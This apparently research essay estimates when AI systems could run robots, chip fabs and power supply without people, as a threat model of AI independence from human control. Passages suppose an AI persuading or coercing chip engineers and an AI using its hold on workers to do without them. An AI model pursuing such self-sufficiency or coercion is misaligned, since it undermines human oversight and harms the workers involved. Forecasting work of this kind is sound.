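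Robot sensors are improving. Figure's newest robot has fingertips that detect a force of about three grams, according to The Decoder, and cameras in its palms for when the head camera can't see the object. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that the control software uses all of these sensors at once. In demonstrations, the robot took a single pill from a box and pushed 5 ml out of a syringe. Figure called the results early, and the demonstrations don't show how often the robot succeeds. At the summit, Maarten Witteveen of MANUS, which makes hand-tracking gloves, said that the industry has solved how to record finger movements but not touch. Useful touch recordings would have to include grip force, when an object begins to slip, how soft it is and how pressure spreads across the contact.

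Binder thinks much cruder hands would be enough. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Both show that an intelligent operator can do skilled work with crude hands. But a person with a split hook often has a natural hand on the other side, and Binder acknowledges that remote manipulators were worth using only where a person couldn't be present. An AI with no people to call on would have the same lack of alternatives, so it could make do with hands that are too slow for any company to buy today.

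The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found that the best-documented long studies of robots in homes still relied on simple grippers. One system, Dobb-E, succeeded 81% of the time after its developers collected 13 hours of data in 22 homes. The survey also cites a two-armed robot that assembled food correctly 75% of the time after 26 hours of training. Food-service operators typically want more than 95% before they commit to a robot.

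### Running time and repairs

A robot has to stop when its battery runs out, it overheats or something breaks. According to Scholz, most prototypes run for two to four hours, while factories need two or three consecutive shifts of eight to twelve hours. Arcelik-LG's robot ran for at most 30 minutes before overheating. Renault found that motors overheat after two to three hours of heavy lifting. Boston Dynamics says that its latest Atlas runs around the clock by swapping its own batteries, and that a worker can replace any limb in under five minutes.

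Ordinary engineering will likely solve overheating and flat batteries. Breakage is a more serious problem, because each broken part needs a replacement and someone to fit it. When Renault tried dexterous hands on metal parts, the hands broke within days. For much of 2025, a Figure robot loaded sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports "minimal hardware failures" over more than 1,250 hours and says the forearm, which packs a lot of machinery into a small, hot space, failed most. According to Heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, Figure had aimed for over 99% correct placement per shift and no human interventions. Assembly Magazine notes that the company did not share how well the robots met those goals.

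These running times are short compared with a human career. A total of 1,250 hours is about 52 days of continuous work. The bearing-plant robots logged roughly 1,000 hours in a year. *PHD-Hand* (2026) reports about 200 hours of use for its prototype 3D-printed hand and leaves a proper durability study for later. IIoT World gives the largest total, 65,000 hours for Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit across all customer sites. That could mean ten robots that each ran for 6,500 hours or a hundred that each ran for 650, and only the first would tell us much about wear.

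*Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists worn joints, tired cables and leaking seals among the ways a humanoid's body degrades, and treats ease of repair as central to whether robots stay useful. Lee gives the example of an elbow motor that wears out after a week, which sends the whole robot back to the factory. He points out that a human body can work for decades and can heal a cut finger.

### Cost

The average price of a humanoid robot fell from $37,000 to $29,600, according to first-half 2026 figures from the market research firm IDC, cited in Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış*. Many of these robots are small machines for laboratories and shows. Scholz said an industrial prototype costs about €250,000, with a target of €30,000, and that actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints, make up 62% of the cost.

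Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This result depends heavily on the robot matching a person's pace 24 hours a day. The founder of the robot maker UBTech has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans", as quoted by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. At the same wage, a $150,000 robot working at half a person's pace for 12 hours a day would do $180 worth of work a day. It would take about 2.3 years to pay for itself, before any spending on electricity, repairs or supervision, so it would not recover its price if it wore out after two years.

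Cost models often assume this problem is solved. Live in the Future describes one that assumes a humanoid robot will work 6,600 hours a year for eight years, with $9,500 a year for maintenance. That is 52,800 hours, more than 40 times what Figure's robots logged at BMW. The survey of robot hands found no peer-reviewed study of whether dexterous robots pay for themselves.

The price of robots matters to an AI mainly because it affects how many robots people build. Companies will stop buying robots that cost more than the workers they replace, even if those robots would be valuable to an AI with no human workers.

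### How many robots people make

Estimates of recent output differ, but all show rapid growth. Epoch estimates about 16,000 humanoids for 2025, while Interact Analysis, a market research firm cited by Food Logistics, counted more than 20,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports IDC's total of nearly 25,000 for the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. IDC's 432% growth in a year means doubling about every five months. Growth may already be slowing, since Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects slightly more than 50,000 for the whole year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*.

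In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (April 2026) asked how quickly factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimated that humanoid production had recently been doubling every six months, but warned against projecting that trend forward because it started from tiny numbers and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing rather than useful work.

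They based one of their two estimates on history. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the surge in wartime demand and 2.8 a year during it. Across the most comparable cases, a surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They supposed that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, by which time output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months. If the surge multiplied the growth factor by as much as in the historical cases, output would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

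The other estimate started from factories and parts. With an unlimited budget, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid uses six. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid uses four. Current output of either type is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other industry used any.

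Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surges. After allowing for both limits, they got lower figures than they would have from history alone.

| Humanoids per year by the end of 2030 | How likely if demand surges at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer supply expands aggressively and new factories open on schedule |
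| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, and probably with simpler hands |

Better hands would need more of the scarce parts. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, each robot could need three times as many reducers. The figures are also based on factories that people still run. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 40,000 workers to build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. Robots could shorten the timetable by helping to build more robots, but Denain and Rivière left that possibility for later work. IDC forecasts 750,000 humanoids in 2030, without assuming any such surge.

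### Bodies or brains

Cotra suspects that control software is the main thing keeping humanoid robots from being useful, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Binder goes further and says that hardware is not the bottleneck. If they are right, existing robots could become useful as soon as better software arrives. Lee expects that once there is a working prototype with human abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years to make it cheap, durable and plentiful.

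Lee and Binder disagree more about wear than about hands. Lee thinks that very reliable, very cheap robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Binder similarly expects factories to mount tools directly on robot arms. On wear, Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow a fully automated economy, which suggests that such an economy could also keep running with robots that wore out ten times sooner. This argument works once robots are abundant, but it is much weaker at the beginning, when every replacement uses up scarce factory capacity.

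The evidence supports both sides on different tasks. Figure's home trials favor Cotra and Binder, since a change in training data raised the success rate from 9% to 56%. Renault's broken robot hands favor Lee. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) attributes 11 of a game-playing robot's failures to hardware and 9 to perception or reasoning, and reports that hardware errors became noticeably more common after about five and a half hours of continuous play. Twenty failures are a small sample, but they fit the paper's suggestion that mechanical problems matter more once the software is reasonably good.

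A fairer test would have today's robots do jobs drawn at random from mines, power stations and chip plants, once with skilled people operating them remotely and once with their own software in control. If the human operators finished 95% of the jobs and the software 50%, the software would be the bottleneck. If the operators failed too, the robots' hardware would be the likelier cause, although a poor video link or the lack of touch could also explain the failures. To measure wear, the test would have to run for months, with a log of every breakdown, replaced part and hour that people spent on repairs.

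Cotra would also watch the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids that companies make. She wonders whether $100 million would buy a great hand, or whether nobody knows how to build one. If general-purpose robot software stagnated over the next few years, she would expect self-sufficiency to come later. Lee would forecast an earlier date if humanoids became cheap and easy to repair sooner than he expects, or if their numbers grew rapidly even though they weren't very good.

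### Service life and the size of the fleet

A rough calculation shows how much depends on how long the robots last. Suppose the AI production stack needs the physical work of 30 million people, a figure chosen to fit Cotra's guess of tens of millions. If each person works one eight-hour shift a day and a robot working at a person's pace covers three, 10 million robots could replace them all. Suppose also that factories make 3 million robots a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

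The fleet stops growing once it reaches yearly output multiplied by service life. If each robot lasts two years, the factories can sustain only 6 million, because from the third year on every new robot replaces one that has worn out. The AI would stay 4 million short indefinitely. Sustaining 10 million requires robots that last more than 3.3 years, or about 29,000 hours at three shifts a day.

| Assumption | Robots needed | Service life needed at 3 million a year |
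|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10 million | 3.3 years |
| Robots work at half a person's pace | 20 million | 6.7 years |
| Charging and cooling limit each robot to two shifts | 15 million | 5 years |
| A quarter of the jobs are so remote that a robot can cover only one shift of work | 15 million | 5 years |

The factories could also make more robots. If they made 10 million a year, each robot would need to last only one year in the base case. An AI might need far fewer than 30 million workers if it only wanted to keep a few data centers running. Lee agrees that if a thousand robots were enough, an AI could manage with ones that broke down every week.

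Repairs would add little work if robots could do them. Suppose each of the 10 million robots breaks down once every 500 hours and takes two hours to fix. That makes 480,000 breakdowns a day and 960,000 hours of repair, enough to employ 120,000 mechanics on eight-hour shifts. Another 40,000 robots working around the clock, or 0.4% of the fleet, could do the same work. An AI could therefore tolerate frequent breakdowns if its robots could repair one another and had the parts. Otherwise, even rare breakdowns would keep it dependent on people. Swapping a limb in five minutes makes repair faster, but the replacement limbs still have to be manufactured.

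### How to read the milestone

The milestone is general physical work without people, so the most informative measure is the hours of human labor a fleet needs per thousand hours it runs. The count should include operators, mechanics and whoever resets the scene after a failure, and it should be taken while the robots do unfamiliar jobs at ordinary sites. For a commercial kitchen, the survey of robot hands proposes at most about one human takeover per robot per hour at peak times. Robots that met this standard would still be far from replacing people. If each takeover lasted five minutes, 10 million robots at that rate would need some 830,000 operators at any moment, or 2.5 million across three shifts.

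Video demonstrations are poor evidence of progress. Companies often speed them up, cut out failures or train the robot on the exact objects in the shot. In Physical Intelligence's demonstration with a key, the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on those particular locks.

Remote operators are human labor too, but they are harder to spot and can make a robot look far more independent than it is. Loki Robotics reports that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for six months, with people remotely handling many of the unusual cases. 1X sells its NEO home robot for $20,000 with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert for harder tasks.

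Sales figures overstate how much useful work humanoids do. Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use, while most of the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. Elon Musk admitted that about 1,000 of Tesla's Optimus robots were not doing "useful work", according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Milestone Tracker (2026)*. AgiBot has proposed a better measure, which multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. This would discount idle robots, but it still leaves out the people who repair them.

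Commercial figures can also make the milestone look further away than it is. Factories have to fence humanoids off or stop them when someone walks near, and in tests by the German institute Fraunhofer IPA, almost all collision results fell in the yellow or red range. An AI running a plant with no people in it could skip those precautions. A count of humanoids could also miss the general-purpose robots that matter most, since several speakers in Stuttgart preferred wheels to legs.

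If Cotra is right about software, a better control program could put the robots now in laboratories and training centers to work within weeks. There are probably fewer than 100,000 humanoids in the world, about 1% of the fleet in the example above, so software alone could not reach the milestone. But these could be the first robots able to help build the rest.

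## Making chips without people

Robots and the AI systems that control them run on chips, so an AI that could not make chips would eventually run out of working ones, however many robots it had. Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, but a large one still employs thousands of people, and the firms that supply it employ many more. This milestone may therefore be further off than the automation suggests.

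### From quartz to accelerator

The chips that matter most to an AI are accelerators, which train and run AI models. Making one starts with heating quartz and carbon in a furnace to produce crude silicon. Chemical plants turn the silicon into a gas, distill out the impurities and turn the gas back into solid silicon, called polysilicon, with less than about one foreign atom in a billion.

Wafer makers melt the polysilicon in a crucible, dip in a small seed crystal and slowly pull out one large crystal. They saw it into discs about 30 centimeters across, called wafers, and polish them. The crucible has to be extremely pure too, and most of the quartz for crucibles comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

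The wafers go to a chip plant (a fab), which builds circuits on them layer by layer. One machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film from a master plate called a mask, and a developer washes part of the film away. Etching machines cut into the exposed areas, other machines lay down new material, and a polisher flattens the surface for the next layer. An advanced chip goes through thousands of steps, which take months.

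The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. *The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, collects other people's figures on these machines. Each costs $180 million to $380 million and makes its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each droplet twice. ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers.

An accelerator also needs very fast memory, made of thin chips stacked and wired together vertically. Packaging joins this memory to the processor on a base with dense wiring between them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, also does much of this packaging. One of its packaging plants has more than 32 kilometers of automated transport, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Opens Advanced Backend Packaging Fab for AI and HPC Products*. But TSMC's packaging tools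 also include "human-in-the-loop" methods, in which people check or correct an AI's judgments.

The table lists the main suppliers at each step. Its division of work between machines and people is approximate, since companies rarely publish the hours spent on each job.

| Step | Main suppliers | Machines mostly do | People mostly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and polysilicon | One district for most crucible quartz; a handful of polysilicon makers, including Wacker and Hemlock | Purify the silicon under computer control | Mine, watch control rooms, empty and clean reactors |
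| Wafers | Five companies, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO | Pull crystals, saw, polish, inspect | Load furnaces, change crucibles, service saws |
| Lithography | ASML alone for extreme ultraviolet; mostly Japanese firms for the light-sensitive film | Print and check each layer | Install, align and repair the machines |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Run each recipe and correct small drifts | Clean chambers, replace worn parts, trace defects |
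| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Process wafers, then stack and join the chips | Maintain machines, trace defects |
| Packaging | TSMC for most leading accelerators | Move, place, bond and test the parts | Set up new products, settle doubtful inspections |

### What people still do in a fab

In the largest fabs, vehicles on ceiling tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine. TSMC's *intelligent operations* describes mobile robots and a transport system that connects several of the company's biggest plants. Software schedules the wafers and corrects the machines. According to IT-Online, TSMC feeds its process-control models hundreds of thousands of measurements and settings from thousands of steps.

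People still maintain the machines, supply them with parts and look after the building's systems, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, published in the Korean newspaper ETNews. Samsung has set up a robotics team to automate this work. It plans to choose outside robot makers by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into its fabs from 2028. The groundwork is at an early stage, as Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are reportedly still working out how mobile robots in fabs should charge their batteries (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

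Samsung aims to have unmanned fabs by 2030, according to *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026). It has begun sharing live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment makers. Some machines are too sensitive to send out for repair, so the makers' technicians used to travel to the fab to diagnose them. They can now diagnose many faults from the data. TSMC told shareholders that its equipment engineers used augmented reality to diagnose problems remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even with remote diagnosis, someone at the plant still has to fit the new part.

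SK hynix has given two dates for similar goals. In February, Dong-Ilbo's *‘AI 공장장’이 반도체 설계-제조 총괄… 숙련공 노하우도 익힌다* (2026) described the company's first fab at Yongin, due in 2027, as one that AI would run without human intervention. In March, according to 김's *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언…'생산·제조 혁신' 추진*, an SK hynix vice-president set a 2030 target for autonomous fabs and said the company would extend automation to parts supply, chemical handling and maintenance. Both dates could be right if "autonomous" in 2027 means only that software makes the operating decisions.

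Samsung aims to start 50,000 wafers a month at its new site in Taylor, Texas, and expects to create 3,500 jobs there, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*. If each person works 160 hours a month, that is about 11 hours of human labor per wafer. The true figure is probably higher, because job counts like this often leave out contractors and the equipment makers' own staff.

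These workers have a lot of bargaining power. After threatening strikes in 2026, Samsung's union won a bonus worth 10.5% of the company's yearly operating profit, if that profit passes a threshold. Saleem estimates that each employee in the memory business will get about $400,000 this year. Saleem also describes the unmanned fabs as Samsung's way to escape the union, although a company short of skilled staff would want them anyway. An AI that depended on these workers would have the same reasons to pay them well and to look for a way to do without them.

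### An empty plant still needs its suppliers

Even if Samsung succeeds and nobody enters one of its fabs after 2030, trucks would still have to bring in supplies every day, including wafers, masks, light-sensitive film and hundreds of specialty chemicals. The fab would also need a constant supply of very pure water, 2 to 10 million gallons a day according to the essay by dnhkng. Many lithography lasers use neon, and before 2022 Ukraine supplied roughly half the world's chip-grade neon.

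Spare parts may be the most difficult input. Suppose the fab stocks a year's supply of 990 kinds of part and a month's supply of ten others. If those ten come from factories that need people, and those people stop work, the fab can count on running for only about a month. How long it can run unattended depends on which essential part runs out first, so the average stock hardly matters.

Automation can make a fab more dependent on its suppliers. SK hynix expects its robots and smarter logistics to cut its parts inventory by about 30%, which saves money while suppliers are reliable but leaves less stock to use if deliveries stop. A fab with no staff of its own could therefore depend more on its suppliers' workers than it did before.

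To make chips without people, an AI would also need to make the lithography machines, the lasers and mirrors inside them, and the tools that make the mirrors. Clara Collier pointed out in Cotra and Lee's conversation that companies have less reason to automate these upstream suppliers. A company with 80 employees that makes special valves might sell a few thousand a year, too few to justify designing a robot for its workshop, so general-purpose robots would have to do the work.

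### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Jeffrey Heninger argues in an AI Impacts post on AI's dependence on people that good robot hands would not be enough to make chips. Most people have hands that could do any job in a fab, but they still take a long time to learn one. Other organizations have tried to copy the leading chip firms' expertise and found it difficult. An AI could persuade or coerce the engineers into working until it had learned enough, but it would need nearly everyone with the relevant skills, in several countries, to cooperate. Heninger thinks that is much harder than winning over a few chosen people.

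Lee illustrates the same problem with a thought experiment in which chip workers vanish. He imagines thousands of specialists in Taiwan who know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a certain fault.

Differences in yield, the share of chips that work, offer some evidence for this view. According to dnhkng, TSMC got yields of more than 90% on its 3-nanometer chips in 2025, while Samsung got about 50%, although both used ASML's machines. These are second-hand estimates, because chipmakers guard their yields closely. A tiny difference in skill is enough to produce such a gap. If a process has 1,000 steps and each ruins one chip in 10,000, about 90% of the chips work. If each step ruins seven in 10,000, only 50% do.

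However, Samsung does make working chips. A company with a 50% yield can lose its customers, but an AI that only wanted to replace its own hardware would need nearly twice as many wafers. The comparison is also weak evidence about an AI starting with only textbooks, because Samsung has decades of experience of its own.

One of Cotra's two replies to the tacit-knowledge argument is that AI systems will already have trained on the work, because automating a skilled Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. Chip companies have started collecting the necessary records. SK hynix has an AI assistant for new engineers that draws on senior engineers' experience, old technical documents, process recipes and troubleshooting manuals. A sister company, SK AX, is still validating a "master craftsman" AI for the wider SK group. SK AX records sensor readings, alarms and what veteran workers did next, rather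 than asking them to write down what they know, because the same alarm sometimes leads an expert to stop production and sometimes only to keep watching.

Records like these capture decisions better than physical skill. A log can show that a technician tightened a fitting, but not how the fitting felt.

When TSMC built its plant in Arizona, it tried to move its knowledge as well as its machines. AnandTech's *TSMC Offers a Peek at 'Global Gigafab' Process Replication Program* quotes Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, as saying of the set-up and process control there that "everything is actually a copy from Taiwan." Yet in 2023 TSMC postponed mass production from early 2024 to 2025 because too few local workers knew how to install the machines, as Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*. TSMC sent hundreds of people from Taiwan to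 help, and the plant started production in 2025. The lack of skilled workers delayed production by about a year even with copied systems, new machines and hundreds of experts, and nobody has tried to start a plant like this without the experts.

Cotra's other reply is that AIs may learn the work by trial and error, as she expects robots to learn trades. This would be slow in chipmaking. If a wafer takes three months to pass through the fab, an AI that waited for finished chips would get four rounds of feedback a year. It could learn faster by testing a few steps at a time and trying different settings on many wafers at once. Simulation would help too. IT-Online reports that Nvidia software lets TSMC run chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times faster on average. But trial and error breaks machines, and an AI that wrecked a lithography machine would need ASML's people, or their replacements,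 to supply another.

Both replies are much stronger if the AI learns while the engineers are still around. Lee accepts that by then some AI might already have the information the others need. If AIs had worked alongside chip engineers for ten years, his thought experiment would be far less convincing, but an AI that had only read about the work could easily need the decades he suggests.

### Would it pay to automate the rest?

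Lee also doubts that chipmakers will rush to replace their remaining staff. "Are the people the bottleneck?" he asked, when Collier suggested that autonomous fabs would be a huge gain. He expects fabs to have automated most routine tasks already, leaving people to fix machines on the night shift. Replacing them would save thousands of salaries, but he isn't sure it would make the fab much faster.

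On salaries alone, he has a good case. Typical pay in the US chip industry is $127,000 to $187,000, according to figures from the industry group SEMI in TechRadar's *'We just don't see that there's enough technical people in the pipeline'*. At $150,000 each, 3,500 workers cost $525 million a year. A leading fab costs $20 billion to $40 billion, according to dnhkng. Spread over five years, even a $20 billion fab costs $4 billion a year, nearly eight times as much as its staff.

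By the same numbers, a $20 billion plant that opens a year late because nobody can install its machines wastes about $4 billion, or more than seven years' wages. Chipmakers therefore have much more to gain from ending a shortage of skilled people than from cutting wages.

The shortage appears to be real, at least in the United States. A study by McKinsey, SEMI and the National Science Foundation projects that the industry will be short up to 157,000 workers by 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026). Nearly three-quarters of the employers surveyed had significant difficulty hiring engineers, and only about 3% of American engineering students go into the industry. The projection is an upper estimate, and two of the three organizations behind it help run or fund training programs. But TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, also worries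 that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave too few engineers and technicians, according to Focus Taiwan.

So Lee is probably right about established fabs in Taiwan and wrong about new ones elsewhere. He himself suggested that the hard part of building fabs in America might be moving the tacit knowledge there. If so, companies have a strong reason to put that knowledge into software, which is what an AI would need. They have less reason to automate jobs that are easy to teach. KJZZ's *A labor shortage looms in the U.S. chip industry* (2026) describes a 12-week course in Arizona that prepares people with no background in chips, including a schoolteacher and gig workers, for entry-level technician jobs. It includes only about 20 hours of hands-on cleanroom training.

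Fabs might therefore run on AI-directed human labor before they run without people. An AI with the engineers' knowledge could tell recently trained technicians what to check, which part to replace and when to stop. Workers would then lose most of their bargaining power before robots could do their jobs, because the engineers could no longer halt the fab by leaving and the AI could replace the technicians in a few months.

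### How long existing chips would last

An AI that lost its chipmakers could still use the chips already installed, provided it could keep the data centers running. It might also salvage chips from other machines. How long it could continue this way depends on how fast accelerators fail.

There is little good evidence on how long AI accelerators run before they fail. AI Impacts gives their lifetime as about five to seven years, but companies often retire them at around that age because newer models do more work with the same electricity. Companies may therefore replace a chip long before it would have failed, whereas an AI with no better chips would keep using it.

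Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected interruptions stopped the training of its Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia accelerators. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the accelerators' memory caused another 72. Together, that is about 9 faults a year for every 100 accelerators. Permanent losses were probably lower, since a restart or a repair can clear many faults. But these chips were fairly new, and old ones may fail more often.

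A chip failure rate of 10% a year is a reasonable assumption, although nobody has measured it over a decade. If a share *r* of the working chips fails each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 10%, half the stock remains after about 6.6 years and 35% after ten.

| Yearly loss | Time until half remain | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% | 36% |
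| 10% | 6.6 years | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 11% | 1% |

The formula assumes that old chips are no more likely to fail than new ones. If accelerators instead wear out when they are five to seven years old, nearly all would survive for five years and none would be left after seven. An AI planning on the 10% rule would then run out of chips much sooner than it expected. Monitoring failures by age would give it some warning, and it could run the chips cooler and more slowly to make them last longer.

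The stock would also be young. If the world's supply of accelerators had been doubling every year, at least half of them would be less than a year old when production stopped. Better software could also make up for the losses for a while. To offset a 10% annual loss, an AI would need to get about 11% more useful work out of each remaining chip every year.

Replacing lost accelerators would take few wafers. Suppose an AI has 20 million accelerators and loses 2 million a year. A wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest processors. Even if only one in ten worked, the AI would need about 333,000 wafers a year to make one processor per replacement accelerator. That is less than seven months of output at Samsung's target for its Taylor fab, and about 2% of the more than 17 million wafers a year that TSMC gives as its capacity. Accelerators with several processors would need more wafers, and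 making memory would take a second fab.

The AI's fab could be simpler too. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, while an AI supplying itself could make one or two. It could choose an older design that doesn't need extreme ultraviolet light, though the chips would use more electricity for the same work. So the AI wouldn't have to match TSMC in volume or skill. It would still need every step in the supply chain to work, because even a fab that needs only a little pure silicon can't run without it.

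If Lee is right that restarting chip production would take decades, losing 10% of its chips a year would leave the AI with about an eighth of them after 20 years. The first replacements might come while most of the original chips still worked if, as Cotra expects, AIs will have learned most of the work beforehand.

### Signs of progress

A "lights-out" factory could run in the dark because nobody works on the production floor. In a fab, the term usually refers to moving and processing wafers, so a fab could qualify while hundreds of people replaced parts, ran the water and chemical systems, and answered alarms from a control room next door. Company-wide plans are even vaguer. Samsung's plan to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030 covers phones and appliances as well as chips.

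SK hynix's first fab at Yongin will be an early test of such claims. The company is trying to finish the fab's first cleanroom by February 2027 (Han 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). Once the fab is running, the most useful things to find out will be who replaces worn parts, how long the fab goes without anybody entering it and how often equipment makers send engineers.

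Cotra wants a map of everything AI systems depend on, which would include how physically automated TSMC is today. The measures below would be a start.

| Measure | Reading in late 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human labor per wafer | About 11 at Taylor, going by Samsung's targets | Falls if the work moves to contractors or suppliers |
| Unattended run time of a whole fab | Companies don't normally publish it | A short trial can end before anything breaks |
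| Share of repairs that no person touches | Probably very low; Samsung plans to introduce robots in 2028 | Remote diagnosis can pass for automatic repair |
| Essential inputs that come only from staffed firms | Probably nearly all | A count by value hides the cheap part that stops the plant |
| Extra time a new fab takes without visiting experts | No example; Arizona ran about a year late even with them | A delay may be due to permits or construction |

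Progress on the last measure would be the best evidence against the tacit-knowledge argument. If a company used AI guidance and local technicians to open a fab on schedule in a country with no chip industry, that would show that the knowledge can be passed on without bringing in the people who have it.

Commercial plans for unmanned fabs also aim for a higher yield than an AI would need. Chipmakers judge unmanned production against a 90% yield, and they would shut down a fab with a 10% yield. Such a fab could be good enough for an AI, so the ability to run one might exist for years before any company had a reason to try.

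## Power, data centers and repairs without people

A fully automated chip fab would still need electricity, as do data centers, mines and robot chargers. Electricity is the one input that the whole AI production stack shares. Operators keep it flowing by monitoring and adjusting machines, and repair crews go out and fix what breaks. Software could take over most of the monitoring, but repairs require physical work, often hundreds of kilometers from the nearest data center.

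### How long power plants run unattended

Coal plants need people almost constantly. In The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, an engineer who had spent many months in control rooms around the world wrote that a coal plant needs an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Some alarms are minor, such as a warning to flush the ash system, but others mean the steam is too hot or the coal is running low. With the control room empty, the engineer expected many plants to "trip", or shut themselves down automatically. National Geographic, also discussing a zombie apocalypse, reported that fossil-fuel plants trip within 24 hours once fuel stops arriving.

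An AI connected to a plant's controls could answer alarms. It could flush the ash system with a command and would be stuck only when a job needed hands, such as freeing a jammed coal conveyor. Each power source therefore has one run time with nobody at the controls and a longer one with an AI at the controls but no robots. The table gives rough figures for both. The short times for coal and gas with nobody at the controls follow from the two accounts above. The other figures are estimates inferred from how often plants need fuel and service, because nobody tests how long a power station can run without staff.

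| Source | What people do | Nobody at the controls | AI at the controls, no hands | Likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Move coal, clear ash, answer alarms | Hours | Days | Coal and ash handling |
| Gas | Run turbines and pipelines, replace hot parts | Hours to a day | Weeks to months | Gas supply |
| Nuclear | Operate and test the reactor, refuel it | Days to weeks | Months, up to the next refueling | Automatic shutdown after a fault |
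| Hydro | Clear debris, service gates and bearings | Weeks to months | Months to years | Blocked water intakes or cooling pipes |
| Wind | Visit each turbine once or twice a year, replace parts | Weeks to months, with falling output | Months to years, with falling output | Faults that need a visit |
| Solar with batteries | Replace inverters and fans, cut back plants | Months to years | Years, with falling output | Inverters and battery cooling |

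Nuclear reactors go 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so fuel doesn't limit them. But they shut down automatically after many kinds of fault, including the loss of the grid, and then need diesel generators or outside power to keep the fuel cool. Operators also keep reactor controls off outside networks, so an AI would probably need a robot in the control room. Hydroelectric plants are much easier to run without people. Engineers at Hoover Dam told a television documentary that the plant runs automatically and doesn't need people from day to day.

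As with spare parts in a fab, a data center can run without people only until the first essential supply runs out. Even if its gas turbine can run for six months without a visit, the data center can run for only three weeks if that is how long it has chemicals to stop its cooling water from clogging the pipes.

Random breakdowns make the outlook worse. If a chain has three machines and each breaks down once a year on average, the first failure comes after about four months on average.

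Data centers and power plants install backups to guard against equipment failures, but backups depend heavily on repair. Suppose either of two pumps can do the job and each fails once a year on average. With nobody to fix them, the pair lasts about 18 months, with six months until the first failure and another 12 until the second. That is only six months longer than a single pump would last. If a technician can fix a failed pump in a day on average, it takes about 184 years before both are down at once. The average time until both are down is (3λ + μ) / 2λ², where λ is each pump's failure rate and μ is the repair rate.

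### Keeping a grid running, and restarting it

A power grid stores almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. When generation falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. Voltage also has to stay within limits across the network, and it can rise too high in one region while staying normal in another. Power plants disconnect automatically when frequency or voltage goes too far out of range. This protects the plant but leaves the grid with less power, which can cause other plants to disconnect.

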